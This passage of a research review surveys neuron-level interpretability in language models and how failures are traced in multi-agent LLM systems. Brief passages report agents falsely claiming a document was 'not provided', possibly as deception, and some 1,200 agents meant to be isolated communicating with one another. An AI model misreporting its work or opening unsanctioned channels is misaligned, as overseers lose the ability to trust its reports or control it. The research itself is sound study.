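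He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. Much of the apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's function extends step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The neuron would look polysemantic to someone who saw only the final list of inputs, but its history shows how they are connected.

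Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second condition matters because a label broad enough to cover both "iy" and "do it yourself" may be true but not help an analyst predict which other phrases will activate the neuron.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion by examining neurons' outputs. A neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two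 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They accept that facts are spread over many neurons and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But they reply that the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts, so the fact remains readable. This answers the objection that neurons are meaningless, but researchers still have to combine them. The low figure also describes neurons on single occasions, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one role in every context. And a neuron that writes "John" doesn't show which John the model is referring to.

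*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements to accompany Cammarata's essay. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Using descriptions written by AI agents, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, an easy contrast. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulations repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

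Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The falling share suggests that larger models are more selective, but an analyst who has to explain one prediction still has more neurons to account for in a larger model.

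inneratom-ai also checked how much the router contributes to the tidy appearance of expert neurons. In two MoE models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's own grouping did. This supports the concern that Herbst and colleagues' near-perfect scores owed something to the router's filtering. The check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the reply does not test the 90% estimate.

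Parameter decomposition offers some indirect support for neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the hidden state that runs through a transformer, but not among its feed-forward neurons. One of her reasons is that the small language model's decomposition, to which she contributed, found fewer live pieces in the feed-forward networks than there are neurons. The published totals are 12,288 feed-forward neurons and 9,972 live pieces, including those in attention. The count of pieces may be too low, because Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

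### What each unit shows and hides

The methods address partly different questions, so a network can look modular under one method but not under another, as the tanh networks did.

| Unit | What the analyst has to supply | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of neurons | A number of clusters or a rule for choosing it | Which neurons connect mostly to each other | Functions that share neurons |
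| Masked set of weights | A test for each function | Which weights are enough for a known function | Whether the complete network uses them as a unit |
| Block of directions | Two named functions, with examples | Whether one function can fail without the other | Functions that nobody named, and how the weights compute them |
| Piece of the weights | A costly second training run and its settings | Computations that cross heads or other built-in parts | Larger units made of many pieces |
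| Single neuron | No new unit, only a description | What one neuron responds to and writes | Attention, and effects that need many neurons |

Neurons have a practical advantage because they are in the model before any interpretability tool is applied. Two analysts who disagree about how to describe a neuron are still studying the same object, but two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may give them different features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which weakens one of the main reasons for using SAE features instead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.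 For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

Readable units don't guarantee readable connections. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example from a one-layer model that completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the right continuation is "E", but the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" favours "utions". Someone who read the network's strongest connections as its rules would get this case wrong. The researchers distinguish how much a weight affects the output from whether it helps the prediction. Measuring whether it helps is a good way to find misleading weights, but it takes a lot of computation.

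Most of these methods also return a flat list of parts. Pruning and hierarchical clustering produce levels, but the evidence that these levels match a task's structure comes only from small problems. Flint's definition of a comprehensible artefact would require grouping neurons into modules, and those modules into larger ones, with a tested description at each level. Nobody has yet done this for the language models in the neuron debate.

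Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of incidents. He cites urgency as the reason for the shift and does not claim that full decomposition is impossible.

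## Records of systems made of several language-model agents

To study modules inside a single network, researchers first have to find them and then decode what they pass to one another. A system made of several language-model agents seems to avoid both problems, because engineers set the boundaries between the agents and the agents exchange ordinary text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for instance by searching the web, running code or writing to other agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a typical hierarchy, in which a lead agent plans a search and launches several sub-agents to carry out parts of it in parallel. If it is useful to study the interfaces of a modular system first, it should be most useful for systems like these.

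### A team of agents at work

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studies teams built from agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In its legal scenarios, a lead agent prepares a document with help from specialist agents. Each agent can open only its own documents, but it has tools for listing the other agents, sending messages and waiting for replies. Only the lead can submit the finished work.

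Suppose a client asks such a team whether it gave enough notice to end a supply contract on 30 June. The log might contain eight steps:

1. The lead lists the other agents and finds one that holds contracts, one that holds letters and one that reviews drafts.
2. It asks the contracts agent how much notice the contract requires.
3. The contracts agent answers "60 days".
4. The lead asks the letters agent when the client gave notice.
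5. The letters agent answers "15 April".
6. The lead counts 76 days, drafts a memo saying that the notice was valid, and sends it to the reviewer.
7. The reviewer checks the count and approves the memo.
8. The lead submits it.

The memo is wrong because an amendment to the contract had raised the notice period to 90 days. Every message is clear and the arithmetic is correct, so someone who read only the log would have no reason to suspect step 3.

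### What goes wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) contains the best-known catalogue of such failures. Cemri and colleagues developed it from 150 traces (complete logs of single runs), then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces. It has 14 failure modes in three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. The reviewer's approval in step 7 would come under weak verification. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

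Other annotators have agreed less. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced the catalogue to four categories and trained people with software experience to apply them. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 by a related measure, and all three independent annotators chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases. People can evidently use the categories, but careful readers of the same log may still disagree about what went wrong.

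Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs and found 20 failure modes, many of which concern messages that the agents never sent. Lead agents often contacted nobody, even when they had a full list of colleagues. Whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on the wording of the task, particularly whether it mentioned that another agent held the missing documents. Some leads then reported that a document was "not provided" when an agent they had never contacted had it.

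The researchers also found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation, as the reviewer does in the example. Such a team is therefore only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless its designers build in a check.

Successful runs also contain errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In these debates, several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Premature agreement occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful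 ones.

Part of this gap is true almost by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its errors. The agents also ran on fairly small or older open-weight models. Still, the comparison shows that a mistake found in a log is not necessarily the cause of the failure.

### Finding the step that mattered

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several such errors, they choose the earliest. In the example, the decisive error is the contracts agent's answer in step 3.

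Three experts annotated 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm had assembled 126 of these systems, each for a particular task, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system with five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The experts spent about 84 hours on the work, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

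The researchers then asked the language model GPT-4o to name the agent responsible for the error and the decisive step. It identified the agent most accurately when given the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It identified the step most accurately when given one step at a time, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%, little better than the 11.6% expected from random guessing.

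Results have improved greatly since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, presented a method that also uses GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, only prompted newer models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Hand-crafted system: agent | Hand-crafted system: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
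|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |

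The percentages for the prompted models are consistent with test sets of only 28 hand-crafted and 63 generated logs. If so, the highest score for finding the decisive step on the hand-crafted system would be 11 out of 28, and its lead over Liao and colleagues' method could easily be due to chance. Even so, the best methods now find the decisive step in about half of the short logs and in more than a third but less than half of the longer ones, where people most need the help.

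One reason is that an error may not become visible until much later. In the example, the wrong notice period enters at step 3, but the wrong conclusion first appears at step 6. In a log of 100 steps, the gap can be far larger. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that when a small model searched the hand-crafted logs, many of its guesses were more than 30 steps from the true error.

Liao and colleagues' method first finds the step where the failure shows. It then works out which earlier steps supplied the information used there and follows the errors forward from their source. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. A language model then considers up to four candidate errors and judges which correction would have prevented the failure. Without the tracing of information, step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, so reading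 the messages was not enough without knowing which ones depended on which.

Zheng and colleagues instead trained probes to recognise the decisive step from the activations of small open models as they read the log. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the generated logs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of prompting the same model. They conclude that models' activations contain more information about the failure than their written answers do. But they trained the probes on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so the probes may partly have learned where decisive errors tend to occur. It is also odd to need activations to interpret these logs, because their main attraction is that people can read them.

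There may not be one correct step to blame. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the error and didn't. In the example, they would choose step 7 if the reviewer was supposed to check the contract, whereas Zhang and colleagues would choose step 3. Both choices point to a useful repair, but an automated method that learned one convention would score badly under the other.

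### What the messages leave out

The log of the invented task does not show why the contracts agent answered "60 days". The agent may never have received the amendment, or it may have had it and not opened it. The first problem calls for supplying the document and the second for better instructions, but the agent's message is the same in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues' logs record what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from these logs. Chen and colleagues therefore collected 220 failed runs with full records, including each agent's inputs, instructions and use of tools. An automated method given the full records found the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when given only the agents' outputs.

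Information also disappears when agents summarise. According to course slides from UT Austin, a paraphrase loses something at every hand-off, and links to sources, qualifications and open questions go first. The slides recommend passing on the original file instead. "60 days under the original contract; I have not checked for amendments" can easily become "60 days", and the next reader can't tell that a warning is missing.

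Shekkizhar and colleagues add that a false "not provided" may be an honest mistake or a deliberate deception, and that an outsider can't tell which without records of what the agent's computer did. Even a complete record shows what went into each agent's language model and what came out, but not the computation in between, which is as hard to interpret as in any other large model. If the agent gives a reason for its answer, that reason is also an output, and researchers would have to test whether the answer depends on it.

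### The design and the actual communication

A diagram of the agent team can also mislead. *MESA* (2026) points out that a system's declared structure shows only which agents may exchange messages. Which messages influence the result depends on the task and on choices the agents make while they work. Counting the links in the design would therefore overstate the connections in a run where the lead agent contacts no other agents.

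A system's intended design can leave out some of the ways its agents communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had communicated with one another. To find a system's real interfaces, an analyst has to look for every route by which information could travel, including shared files and tools that nobody intended for communication.

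### Experiments on readable messages

Despite these gaps, logs have several advantages over activations. The most basic is that people can check a message against the facts. Anyone with the contract can check whether "60 days" is true, but they would have to interpret an activation before they had a claim to check.

Readable messages also make interventions simpler. A researcher can change "60 days" to "90 days", run the later steps again and see whether the memo changes. This interchange intervention requires no search for a suitable mapping, so it avoids the objection that a flexible mapping can itself perform the computation attributed to the model. The result shows whether later agents use the message, but not how they process it.

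*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) applies this idea to safety. The experiments record the earlier part of a run once and keep it fixed. The agent that has to act then receives the original message, no message, or a neutral one in the same format. The neutral message helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message. Communication made the agents' actions safer in some settings and less safe in others. The tasks were artificial and involved only one action, so the results are weak evidence of how often deployed systems fail. However, the design isolates the effect of a message, which isn't possible by reading the log alone.

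Rerunning a system helps only to a limited extent. Chen and colleagues let their automated method restart a run from a chosen step to test suspected errors, but this raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Language models can also respond differently to the same input, so one changed outcome may be due to chance, and researchers need to repeat the test, as they do with swaps inside a network.

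Logs are more dependable for finding patterns across many runs. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were poor at explaining individual failures, but all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if no single diagnosis was trustworthy.

All these advantages depend on the agents' using text, which takes a lot of computation because one model has to write each message token by token and another has to process it again. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that avoid this by passing hidden states from one model to the next through a small trained link. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), the researchers had to replace such messages in controlled experiments to learn whether the receiving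 agent used their content, because the system's overall performance could not show this. The agents in these systems still have names and clear boundaries, but an analyst has to decode what passes between them, as with the modules inside a single network.
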